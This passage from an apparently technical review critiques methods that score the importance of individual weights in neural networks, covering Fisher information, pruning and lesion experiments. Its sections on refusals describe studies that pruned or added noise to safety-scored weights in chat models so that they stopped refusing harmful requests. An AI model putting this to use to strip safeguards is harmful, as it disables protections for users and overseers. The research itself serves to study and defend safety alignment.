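Saturation affects the ranking because it doesn't shrink every score equally. The model's confidence varies between examples, so the examples it finds hard dominate the ranking. Wiest measured how much each example added to the total score and found that, in image classification and regression, the contribution at the 95th percentile was more than 1,000 times the contribution at the 5th.

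Saturation also distorts subtraction, even if it affects all target examples equally. Suppose training raises the model's confidence on the target data from 0.5 to 0.99 and so divides the four target scores in the table by 2,500. With β = 1, the differences become −9.0 for A, −0.10 for B, −0.01 for C and −20 for D. This ranks the weights C, B, A, D, from the lowest general score to the highest, so the target data no longer affect the order. The ratio and the set difference still give the same answers as before.

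In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), computing the scores after training had converged made the EWC penalty only about one ten-thousandth of the main loss, and it had no effect. The paper's solution was to compute the scores earlier, after ten passes through the data. This gives larger scores, but they describe a model that is still learning. The formula squares the gradients of whole batches, so some of the shrinkage may have come from gradients cancelling within a batch. A larger λ would have restored the size of the penalty without changing when the scores were computed.

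Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the signs of the raw outputs. In a yes-or-no model, this replaces (1 − p)² with p², where p is the probability of the recorded answer. In a model trained in turn on four tasks involving images and text, it raised final average accuracy from 43.0% with ordinary EWC to 52.6%. This suggests that low scores for well-learned behaviour can do real damage. But the reversed score no longer measures how small changes affect the original loss, and it gives little weight to behaviour the model has only half learned.

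### Fisher information along a model's own text

*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, September 2026) examines how the true Fisher information behaves on text that the model itself generates.

At one position in a text, let jₐ be the derivative of token a's logit with respect to a weight. The derivative of the token's log-probability is jₐ minus the average of jₐ over the model's predicted distribution. The weight's Fisher information at that position is therefore the variance of jₐ under that distribution. This equals half the average squared difference between the j values of two tokens drawn independently from it.

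A weight can therefore strongly affect the raw outputs and still score zero, if it raises them all by the same amount. In the study's example, a text begins "She drank a cup of". A weight that raises the outputs for liquids in general may raise "tea" and "coffee" together, which hardly changes the choice between them.

The researchers tested whether likely tokens respond alike by comparing pairs drawn from the model's predictions with pairs drawn uniformly from its vocabulary. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with about 1.7 billion weights, on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Before training, the average Fisher information was 22 × 10⁻⁶ with the model's probabilities and 141 × 10⁻⁶ with uniform ones, a ratio of 0.16. After 1,000 training steps, the ratio was 0.04.

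The researchers conclude that high-probability tokens tend to have similar sensitivities, but saturation could produce the same result. If a model gives one token probability 0.99, two draws from its predictions are the same token 98% of the time, and identical tokens contribute zero. The ratio would then be about 0.02 even if the sensitivities of different tokens were as dissimilar as those of tokens chosen at random. Comparing only pairs of different tokens would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, scores are much lower on the tokens a model is likely to produce, and a learned behaviour consists largely of such tokens.

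The study also shows why high-scoring weights matter for training. The expected gradient for a weight is the average of a × h, where h is the gradient of a response's log-probability and a is a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a is the response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|expected gradient| ≤ √(average of a²) × √F

where F is the weight's Fisher information. A weight with a small F therefore cannot have a large expected gradient unless the signal is large. In the experiment, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47% of the top 1% by gradient size, compared with 1% expected by chance.

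The researchers then trained only the weights with the highest initial Fisher information and froze the rest. The model solved 22.7% of the test problems before training and 56.4% after all its weights were trained.

| Share of weights trained | Highest Fisher: problems solved (%) | Random weights: problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51.4 | 23.9 |
| 1% | 55.0 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 56.0 | 47.6 |

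This is strong evidence that the score finds weights through which a model can learn efficiently. The list was also fairly stable, with more than 70% of the top weights still at the top after 1,000 steps of ordinary training.

The researchers computed the scores on mathematics prompts but compared the selected weights only with random ones, which is weak evidence that the selected weights are specific to mathematics. Weights selected using ordinary text might have worked as well. The score calculation also didn't use the reward, so it cannot distinguish weights that make an answer correct from weights that affect only its wording.

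## Testing whether top-scored weights control a behaviour

If damaging the top-scored weights harms a behaviour, the behaviour relies on those weights. But everything else the model does may rely on them too, so how much a perturbation test proves depends on its controls.

### What a convincing test needs

Researchers who use random weights as a control should draw several sets, because a few weights can cause most of the damage and any single set will probably miss them.

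Top-scored weights often cluster in a few matrices, while randomly chosen weights are spread across the network. Suppose a network has 100 matrices of equal size and the top 1% of its weights all lie in two of them. Changing those weights alters half of each of the two matrices, while changing a random 1% alters about 1% of every matrix. If changing the top-scored weights does more damage, the cause might be their concentration rather than anything the scores measured. A layer-matched control avoids this problem by drawing as many random weights from each matrix as there are top-scored weights in it.

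Researchers also have to disturb the top-scored weights and the control weights by the same amount. Zeroing changes large weights more than small ones, so zeroing the top-scored weights can do more harm just because they are larger than average. Researchers can add noise of equal strength to both groups, or pick control weights of similar size to the top-scored ones.

Researchers should measure the behaviour on examples not used for scoring, ideally from another dataset. They should also measure general ability, because a model that can produce only gibberish fails every test. A crossed test is better. In this test, researchers select weights for two behaviours in the same way, damage each set in turn, and measure both behaviours each time. If damaging each set mainly harms the behaviour it was selected for, general damage can't explain the result.

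The choice of what fraction of weights to change can also mislead. Suppose researchers try 25 fractions, none of which has any real effect, and the test score varies at random with a standard deviation of 3 points. The worst of the 25 results will be about 6 points too low by chance. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the fraction in advance or reporting every fraction they tried.

Li, Su and colleagues set three conditions for calling a group of weights a "safety region". Changing it must change the model's safety, other abilities must stay intact, and different datasets must lead to the same region. They found that earlier studies had checked the first two conditions to some extent but not the third. Scoring whole rows and columns of matrices instead of single weights didn't make the regions match. Across ten datasets, the lists of top-scored rows and columns overlapped by 0.48 to 0.62,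 and by only 0.14 to 0.19 after the team removed those that mattered for general instructions.

### Damaging theory of mind

Wu and colleagues' theory-of-mind experiment is one of the few that use the criticality score itself. They test the model on short stories. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without looking inside. The model should predict that Sam expects chocolate. In the control versions, the character's belief is true, for example because she opens the bag.

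To score the weights, the researchers wrote new stories of the same kind and computed the average squared gradient of the loss on the last token. They also scored the weights on ordinary web text, using the loss on every token. They then selected weights by set difference within each matrix and replaced them with the average of the matrix's other weights. That average is usually close to zero, so replacing a weight with it nearly deletes the weight.

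They tried 25 fractions, up to 0.005% of each matrix, and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most. That fraction was 0.003% for Llama3-8B and 0.004% for Qwen2.5-7B, before they removed the weights on the general list. The table gives results for five of their 15 models, from the April 2025 preprint. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

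| Model | Theory of mind, intact (%) | Theory of mind, damaged (%) | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 61.7 | 49.0 | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.6 | 50.9 | 6.25 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 43.4 | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3 | 38.1 | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Of the 14 models other than Jamba, all but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost between 6 and 23 points. Changing the same fractions of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

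Picking the worst fraction exaggerates the losses, but it is unlikely to have caused the large ones, since the same search on Jamba found no fraction that lowered its score. The losses of 6 to 8 points in a few models could more easily be a result of this selection. Wu and colleagues could have resolved this by choosing the fraction on half of the stories and reporting the result on the other half.

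### How the damage spreads

Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how these models keep track of word order. In an attention head, each query and each key is a list of numbers. Most current models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which groups these numbers into pairs and rotates each pair, like a clock hand, by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, only the difference between the two angles matters, so the result depends on how far apart the tokens are.

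RoPE rotates some pairs quickly and others slowly. In the models that use it, the largest query and key values appeared in a few of the slower pairs, and the selected weights clustered around the same pairs. In one early layer of Llama3-8B, for example, the values and the concentration of selected weights both peaked near pair 40.

Damaging these weights disturbed the "attention sink". Often no token is useful to an attention head, and the head then puts most of its attention on the first token of the text. It does so because its query is nearly at right angles to the other keys but forms a smaller angle with the first token's key. After the damage, that smaller angle grew from an average of 66.5° to 69.2°, and both the query and the key became slightly shorter. These averages imply that the dot product of the query and key fell by about 19%, so some attention shifted to other tokens. In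 layer 10, more than 30% of the sinks shifted. One head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wu and colleagues measured the angles only at positions where the sink had shifted, which overstates the typical change. They also didn't test whether repairing the sink would restore the answers. Jamba's score did not fall, which fits their account because Jamba does not use RoPE. But Jamba also replaces many attention layers with a different kind of layer, so either difference could explain the result.

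### Whether the damage was specific

If the explanation is right, the selected weights help the model read any text, and theory of mind is only one of the skills that depend on them. Other results support this explanation. Wu and colleagues asked the models to repeat passages of up to 100 tokens word for word, and most of the damaged models did markedly worse, especially on long passages. Most also did worse on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The losses were larger in subjects such as logical fallacies and moral scenarios than in high-school mathematics, where some models improved.

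The modest rises in perplexity also matter. The damaged Llama3-8B scored 49.0% on theory of mind with a perplexity of 7.46. The intact Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model of the same family, scored 50.6% with a perplexity of 7.82. On these two measures, the damage had about the same effect as replacing the model with one less than half its size. The Llama3.1-8B result is better evidence for a specific effect, because that model lost nearly 10 points on theory of mind while its perplexity hardly rose.

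The separate results for each type of story weaken the case further. A model that had lost only its theory of mind could still track where things are, so it would fail the false-belief stories but pass the controls, in which the character's belief is true. Llama3-8B comes close to this pattern, with losses of 34 and 28 points on the two kinds of false-belief story and an average loss of 7 points on the controls. But in nine of the 14 models with RoPE, scores fell more on the controls than on the false-belief stories. Qwen2-7B's average on the false-belief stories did not change, while its average on the controls fell by 22.5 points. Some of the smaller models had false-belief scores too low to fall much, but Qwen2-7B answered half of one kind correctly before the damage.

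The random control should also have used weights of the same size as the selected ones. In the query and key matrices, the selected weights were much larger than in the other matrices, so replacing them with an average disturbed the attention heads more. The most informative addition would have been a crossed test, in which weights selected on arithmetic or copying are damaged in the same way. If damaging those weights hurt theory of mind just as much, the stories used for scoring would hardly matter.

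A journal version, *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025. A press release, Stevens Institute of Technology's *Mind Readers* (2025), describes the finding as a small, specialized set of connections that models use for social reasoning, and says the work might lead to models that activate only the weights a task requires. The experiment doesn't support that hope. It shows that the models do worse without a few particular weights, but not that they could manage with only those.

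### Lesions in multilingual models

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) did include a crossed test in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, a study of language models and the brain. They trained six models further on novels in English, Chinese or French. They then scored each weight for each language by multiplying its size by the sum of its absolute gradients over the training steps. This is a deletion score, which suits their test because they set the selected weights to zero.

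The experiment zeroed two kinds of weights. The "core" weights had the highest total score over the three languages. The language-specific weights ranked much higher for one language than for the other two. For example, a weight that ranked above 99% of the others for French, 70% for English and 60% for Chinese would get a French-specific score of 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. For each kind, the experiment zeroed the top 1% of weights within each component of each layer, which prevents the damage from concentrating in a few matrices.

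Cui and colleagues used brain scans recorded while 112 people listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language for about 100 minutes. They tested how well each model's internal activations for the same text predicted the listeners' brain activity. Zeroing the core weights reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60%.

That result is weak evidence about brain activity in particular, because the damage destroyed the model's ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would result in a perplexity of about 150,000. Almost any measure computed from such a damaged model would get worse. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that neither their random control nor the concentration of the losses in the brain's language areas rules out purely general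 damage, though they argue that both make it less likely. They propose zeroing different percentages of the weights, and comparing sets of weights whose removal harms language ability equally.

The language-specific lesions are more informative, although their effects were smaller. In Mistral-8B, each lesion worsened the predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. The three lesions removed the same share of every component, so neither the number of weights nor their location by layer can explain this pattern. The English lesion also affected French speakers more than Chinese speakers, and the French lesion affected English speakers more than Chinese speakers, as one might expect of related languages. For the six models together, Cui and colleagues report a relative index, which shows where in the brain one lesion did more harm than the others but not how much more.

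### Early tests on refusals

The best-known early test for safety is *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which used a version of the SNIP score on two Llama 2 chat models. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores made the models stop refusing, but it also destroyed much of their general ability. When the researchers removed only those safety weights that did not also matter for ordinary instructions, refusals still broke down, and general ability suffered far less. Wu and colleagues later used the same set difference for theory of mind.

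Tests of general ability matter especially here because Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases. Gibberish contains none of them either, so without these tests nobody could distinguish a model that had lost its safeguards from one that could no longer write coherently.

They also showed why researchers need perturbation tests. For more than half of the attention heads they examined, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy using the head's output. Yet choosing heads by this accuracy isolated refusals less well than the set difference did. Many heads contained information about harm, including some that were not responsible for the refusals.

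### Expected Safety Impact

Qi and colleagues replaced the loss on a fixed refusal with a direct rating of safety. Let S be the average safety rating of a model's own replies to harmful requests. If a weight w moves by δ, then S changes by about δ × dS/dw. They estimate the likely size of δ by a standard deviation, σ, which gives the Expected Safety Impact (ESI):

ESI(w) = |σ × dS/dw|

A single weight in a finished model has only one value, so σ must measure the spread of a group of weights, presumably those in the same matrix. Within a group, ESI ranks weights in the same order as the absolute gradient of S, and σ affects only comparisons between groups. Unlike the criticality score, ESI averages the gradients over requests before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects on different replies can cancel.

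The rating comes from a judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. S is the average probability it assigns to "safe". A reply consists of separate tokens, and one can't take a gradient through a choice between them. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each token with a mixture of tokens, which they compute by adding random noise to the model's raw outputs, dividing by a small number and applying the softmax. The mixture is almost entirely one token but still changes smoothly with the weights, so the chain rule can carry the gradient from the judge's rating back into the model.

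To test the score, they added random noise to the top-ranked weights and measured the attack success rate. They computed the scores on one set of harmful requests and tested the models on two others, HarmBench and WildJailbreak. These are the HarmBench results with noise on 1% of the weights:

| How they chose the weights | Llama3-8B (%) | Llama3-70B (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15.3 | 16.2 | 3.2 |
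| At random | 15.6 | 16.9 | 3.5 |
| Effect of removing whole rows or columns | 28.5 | 31.8 | 10.5 |
| Raw gradient of the loss | 32.4 | 37.5 | 5.8 |
| Wanda | 36.8 | 40.0 | 7.5 |
| SNIP | 37.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 |
| ESI | 59.1 | 56.3 | 24.2 |

(All three are the versions trained to follow instructions.)

This test meets several of the conditions. The requests were new, and Qi and colleagues reported all five fractions they tried, from 0.1% to 5%. ESI did the most damage at every fraction in all the models. Using a different judge in the score hardly changed the results: Llama3-8B's rate was 59.3% instead of 59.1%. The measure of success was also strict. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply got a 5, for full compliance. Gibberish would not have qualified, so the models must still have been able to write coherent answers at least some of the time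 despite the noise.

The random control is less convincing because it was not matched by layer. In Llama3-8B and the other dense models (those that use all their weights for every token), the high-scoring weights lay mainly in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, which determine what information an attention head passes on. These matrices hold only about 1.7% of Llama3-8B's weights. If half of the top 1% lay there, the noise would affect about 30% of all the value weights, compared with about 1% if it were added to a random 1% of the model's weights.

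Qi and colleagues don't state how strong the noise was, which affects how to interpret the comparison with the other scores. If every weight received noise of the same strength, the test favoured the raw gradient, and ESI still did better. If the noise was proportional to σ, the test favoured ESI, because its formula matched the noise. Qi and colleagues also didn't measure general ability in this test, so the noise may have harmed much besides safety.

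ESI differs from the raw gradient both in using the judge's rating and in multiplying by σ, and the comparison doesn't show which change produced the gain. The judge's rating seems the more likely source, since the judge treats all refusals alike. Testing |dS/dw| without σ would show whether this is right. The table also omits the averaged squared gradient, so it doesn't show how the criticality score would have performed.

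### Where the safety weights lie

In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts, the high-scoring weights were mainly in the experts of the late layers. Qi and colleagues located them by adding up the ESI of all the weights in each component. This total tends to be higher for components with more weights, and the experts hold most of the weights in these models, so some of the difference between experts and value matrices may be due to size. Size is less likely to explain the shift from middle to late layers, because a model's layers are usually about equally large.

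Knowing the location would be more useful if it were stable. Changing the judge is one way to test this, but the findings of Li, Su and colleagues suggest that changing the requests is a harder test. Qi and colleagues drew all the requests for their scores from a single dataset.

### Training and freezing the selected weights

Qi and colleagues also based two training methods on the ranking. Their paper appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

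Safety Enhancement Tuning is for models with no safety training. It trains only the top 1% of weights by ESI, for 100 steps, on examples of safe replies. On HarmBench, it cut the attack success rate against the base version of Llama3-8B from 41.2% to 7.4%. Training a random 1% of weights cut the rate only to 34.8%, while training all the weights cut it to 5.9%. Training the top 1% caused almost no loss of ability on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, whereas training all the weights lowered the scores. For a second safety dataset, the paper reports the rate inconsistently, as 5.2% in a table and 9.1% in the text, but both are far below the result for random weights.

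This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that safety depends on those specific weights. In the mathematics experiment by Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, training a small set of weights with high Fisher information also worked far better than training random ones. Weights with large gradients may be quick to train on any task. Qi and colleagues could separate the two explanations by applying the same safety training to weights that score high on ordinary text.

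Safety Preserving Adaptation is for models that are already safe and need to learn something new. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even on harmless data. The method freezes the high-scoring weights and trains only the 10% with the lowest ESI. After Llama3-8B learned from grade-school mathematics problems, the results were as follows:

| Weights trained | Mathematics accuracy (%) | HarmBench attack success (%) | WildJailbreak attack success (%) |
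|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 15.0 | 30.5 |
| Random 10% | 77.8 | 26.1 | 47.1 |
| Lowest 10% by ESI | 78.0 | 15.6 | 32.3 |

The control is better here because training either group of weights taught the model the mathematics equally well, so the low-scoring weights weren't simply unresponsive to training. Across three models and three tasks, attack success rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points on HarmBench and by 1.7 to 2.0 points on WildJailbreak. The abstract's figure of at most 1% therefore slightly understates the loss of safety.

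Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the others on ordinary instructions. Freezing helped protect the model's safety only when the training was very short and they froze more than half of the weights. This is compatible with the later result from Qi and colleagues, who froze 90% of the weights and chose the remaining 10% for having the least effect on safety. Freezing only the top-ranked weights leaves many others free to change, and Wei and colleagues suggest that training can then create new pathways that bypass the frozen safeguards.

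## Redundant and interacting weights

Premise 4 is that interactions between weights are small enough to ignore. If it holds, the harm from changing many weights at once is the sum of the harms from changing each one alone. That sum can be far too low when several weights have the same function, because the others partly compensate when only one is changed.

### One weight split in two

Suppose we replace w1, which is 1.10 at the best fit, with two weights of 0.55 that both multiply x1. Every prediction stays the same. Deleting one of the two weights lowers the predicted probability of yes for the first group of examples from 0.75 to 0.63, and deleting both lowers it to 0.50.

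| Weights deleted | Actual rise in average loss | Diagonal formula | Formula with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Both halves | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.057 |

Deleting both halves does about twice as much harm as the two single deletions added together. The diagonal formula underestimates the joint harm because it only adds ½ × 0.094 × 0.55² for each half. The Hessian entry for the interaction between the halves is also 0.094, since moving either half has the same effect on the prediction. Including this interaction gives ½ × 0.094 × (0.55 + 0.55)², or 0.057.

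The gap grows with the number of copies. If ten weights of 0.11 replace the original weight, deleting one raises the loss by about 0.0006, so the ten separate increases add up to about 0.006. Deleting all ten together raises it by 0.065. The criticality score of each copy stays at 0.094, because splitting a weight doesn't change its gradient. Every copy therefore ranks as high as the original weight, while a test that deletes one weight at a time would make each one look unimportant.

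Interactions can also make deleting two weights together less harmful than deleting either one alone. If the two weights are 3 and −1.9, their sum is still 1.10. Deleting the first raises the loss by 0.50 and deleting the second raises it by 0.12, but deleting both raises it by only 0.065.

Premise 4 matters much less for random noise. If each weight moves up or down independently of the others, the product of any two movements averages to zero, so the interaction terms disappear from the expected harm and the diagonal formula is as good as the full one. The interaction terms don't cancel under deletion, because it moves every copy in the same direction. Retraining can also move many weights together.

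### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to the diagonal approximation because the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they had tried. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to limit the damage. The predicted rise in loss from deleting weight q is

w_q² / (2 × [H⁻¹]_qq)

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry for that weight in the inverse of the full Hessian. If there are no interactions, this entry is 1/h and the formula reduces to ½·h·w², the score from *Optimal Brain Damage*.

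One test of Optimal Brain Surgeon used a network with nine weights that had learned "exclusive or" (answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is on). Deleting the smallest weight, or the one with the lowest diagonal score, left a network that could not solve the problem even after retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the rest, and the network again made no errors. On three larger logic problems, it produced networks with 14, 15 and 4 weights that matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39.

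The two halves of w1 have identical rows in the Hessian, so the matrix has no inverse. Hassibi and Stork handle such cases by adding a small constant to the diagonal. The predicted increase in loss from deleting either half is then close to zero, because the method doubles the other half to 1.10. That is ideal for someone who wants a smaller network. But someone asking which weights the predictions rely on would find that both halves score almost nothing, even though the predictions for the first group depend entirely on the two together.

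The method also takes too much computation for a large network. With P examples and n weights, computing the inverse takes time proportional to P × n². For Llama 3.1 8B, even storing the matrix is impractical.

*Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) made the calculation feasible by treating each layer separately and replacing the network's loss with the change in that layer's output. Two weights then interact only if they feed the same neuron, and the strength of the interaction is the average product of their inputs. All the neurons in a layer share one matrix of these products, which has about 17 million entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

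Pruning research still uses these ideas. *Thanos* (2025) builds on Optimal Brain Surgeon to compress large language models, and *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes how the layer-wise version compensates for deleted weights by adjusting surviving ones with correlated inputs. But the layer-wise loss, like Wanda's, leaves out what later layers do with the output.

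### Predicting the effect of deleting a set

Optimal Brain Surgeon accounts for interactions when it adjusts the surviving weights, but it still chooses which weight to delete one at a time. Benbaki, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast as CHITA*, wanted to choose whole sets. They noticed that they could do this without building the huge matrix if they used the empirical Fisher, because each of its entries is just an average of products of per-example gradients. Leaving out the slope term, the predicted rise in loss from deleting a set of weights is

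½ × the average over examples of (the sum over the set of w × gradient)²

This formula adds the w × gradient products before squaring, whereas the diagonal formula squares each one separately. For the two halves of w1, this formula gives 0.057, the same value as the full Hessian.

This formula deserves wider use in research on criticality. Checking a chosen set of weights takes one running total per example and uses the same gradients as the criticality score. Finding the best set is much harder because there are too many possible sets to check them all. Benbaki and colleagues use an approximate search, which deleted 80% of the weights in a 4.2-million-weight network in under a minute. An earlier method that also considered joint effects took hours on a network of that size. The formula's prediction still depends on the empirical Fisher and the quadratic approximation, so it can fail for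 the reasons already given.

There is some evidence that accounting for even some of the interactions helps. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), Singh and Alistarh kept the interactions within blocks of weights and predicted the loss along the direction of pruning more accurately than with the diagonal Fisher.

### Redundant parts in small transformers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradients with the effects of removal in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each had four layers, with four attention heads and one feed-forward block per layer, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained them to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. For each component, Ye measured the size of the gradient and the accuracy lost when the component's output was replaced with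 its average.

The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting. For sorting, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across training runs. Components with large gradients but little effect when removed, which Ye calls "Gradient Bloats", were mostly in the early layers.

On sorting, removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure is the joint drop divided by the average drop for one component, not by the sum of the individual drops. In a separate test, removing two such components lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, about four times the sum of two average single drops. The interaction is therefore strong, but smaller than the factor of 14 suggests. It also varied between runs, and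 in one run removing the components lowered accuracy by 9 points each but only 14 together.

Ye concludes that gradient size fails to identify the components that matter. The sorting results support a different reading, that components with large gradients did matter but removing them one at a time didn't show it, as with the copies of w1. When Ye removed two components at a time on sorting, the high-gradient ones caused a larger loss (25.4 points) than the "Hidden Heroes" (13.9 points), which have small gradients but large individual effects. The reversal results are better evidence for Ye's conclusion, because removing two Hidden Heroes caused a loss of 36.4 points and removing two high-gradient components ("Gradient Bloats") caused a loss of 10.1.

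These results apply only loosely to criticality scores. Ye ranked 20 whole components rather than billions of weights. Ye also used the size of each batch's gradient in the value and output matrices rather than averaging squared per-example gradients. The tasks were simple and artificial. Ye expects more redundancy in larger models but leaves testing them to future work.

### A check on a language model

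Wu and colleagues checked premise 4 before using the score to study theory of mind. They randomly drew 100 weights from each of the main matrices in every layer of Llama3-8B and used the empirical Fisher to compute all the interactions within each sample. The diagonal entries were orders of magnitude larger than the off-diagonal entries, so they treated the interactions as negligible.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because interactions far outnumber diagonal entries. A query matrix in this model is 4,096 by 4,096, so each weight has almost 17 million partners in its own matrix alone. Changing m weights involves m diagonal terms and m × (m − 1) interaction terms.

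Suppose that every interaction is 1,000 times smaller than the diagonal entries and that all the weights move by the same amount. If the interactions all raise the loss, they outweigh the diagonal terms once a set contains more than about 1,000 weights. The largest set that Wu and colleagues could have changed in Llama3-8B, at 0.003% of each matrix, has roughly 200,000 weights, so the interactions would contribute about 200 times as much as the diagonal terms. If their signs were random instead, the interactions would mostly cancel and typically contribute about 0.1% as much as the diagonal terms, however large the set. Wu and colleagues averaged the interactions' absolute values, which removed the signs needed to tell these cases apart.

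The random sample also left out the pairs most likely to interact. At a single token, a weight's gradient is its input multiplied by the gradient at the neuron it feeds, so weights that share an input or a neuron have a common factor in their gradients. A random sample of 100 weights from a query matrix contains 4,950 pairs, of which only two or three would share a row or column. The selected weights instead formed a low-rank pattern in the query and key matrices, which suggests that many of them shared rows or columns.

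The formula from Benbaki and colleagues would allow a more direct check. Wu and colleagues could use it to predict the damage for their selected weights with and without interactions, then compare both predictions with the actual rise in loss.

### Sets of critical neurons

Another approach is to search for a set whose joint removal breaks the model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, did this for neurons in 21 language models. They added random noise to the model's representation of a short text 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their outputs changed. They set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

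Between 3 and 45 neurons were enough, most of them outputs of the last matrix in a feed-forward block. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. (The paper's summary speaks of 20 orders of magnitude for a model of this size, but its results give that figure for Gemma-7B.)

The most useful result comes from two smaller models in which the search found four neurons. Qin and colleagues measured perplexity for every possible combination of the four:

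| Neurons set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |

A researcher who removed these neurons one at a time would see perplexity rise by at most 3% and might conclude that none of them was important. Measuring every pair would not reveal the collapse either, and the quadratic formula could not have predicted it from the small effects of one or two removals, because it contains only single and pairwise terms. Premise 4 can therefore fail in a way that even the full Hessian doesn't capture.

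The search only tries sets taken from the top of one ranking, so it can miss a smaller set that includes a lower-ranked neuron. The combinations in the table rule out smaller sets only among the same four neurons. The search also looks for total collapse. After the removals, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Finding a set that controls refusals would instead require a loss for refusals and a limit on the damage to other abilities.

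Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by gradient size, and zeroing up to 1,000 neurons chosen this way raised perplexity only modestly. Zeroing puts the plain gradient at a disadvantage, as it did in the masking tests by Datta and colleagues. Ranking neurons by the gradient multiplied by the neuron's output would have been a fairer comparison.

### Whether single weights are the right unit

If many weights work together, scoring the group may make more sense than scoring its members. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, or pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A piece can involve every weight in the matrix, and each weight can contribute to many pieces. The two halves of w1 could form a single piece, and removing it would raise the loss by the full 0.065.

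The method trains the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible on any given input. For example, a prompt about the sky should not need the pieces that store the capital of France (adapted from Goodfire's *Paper Summary*). A second network learns to predict which pieces are needed at each position in the text. The output must stay nearly the same when the method removes the other pieces, wholly or partly, in any combination. This requirement deals with redundancy, because if the second network marked both copies of a duplicated mechanism as unneeded, removing both would change the output.

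Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position.

In one of their examples, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". With everything else removed, six pieces were enough to reproduce this prediction, and the probability rose to 0.895. But when the researchers put back a harmful combination of the other pieces, it fell below 0.0005. Requiring the prediction to hold under such combinations increased the number of pieces from six to 150. Most of the extra pieces may be needed to suppress other predictions. A small set of weights can therefore be sufficient for a behaviour but only a small part of what the model uses to produce it.

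Pieces still interact, though perhaps less than redundant weights do. In a bracket-closing example, removing one piece raised the loss on the correct symbol by 1.24, removing another raised it by 0.81, and removing both raised it by 2.48. The two separate effects add up to 2.05, slightly less than the effect of removing both.

The decomposition is far from exact. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as needed, its loss on ordinary text rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. Training the pieces and the second network also takes far more computation than a few hundred backward passes.

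### Interference weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied virtual weights rather than individual parameters. A virtual weight is a direct connection between two units that people can interpret, such as an input token and a possible next token. The researchers multiplied together the matrices of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, which produced about 331 million virtual weights.

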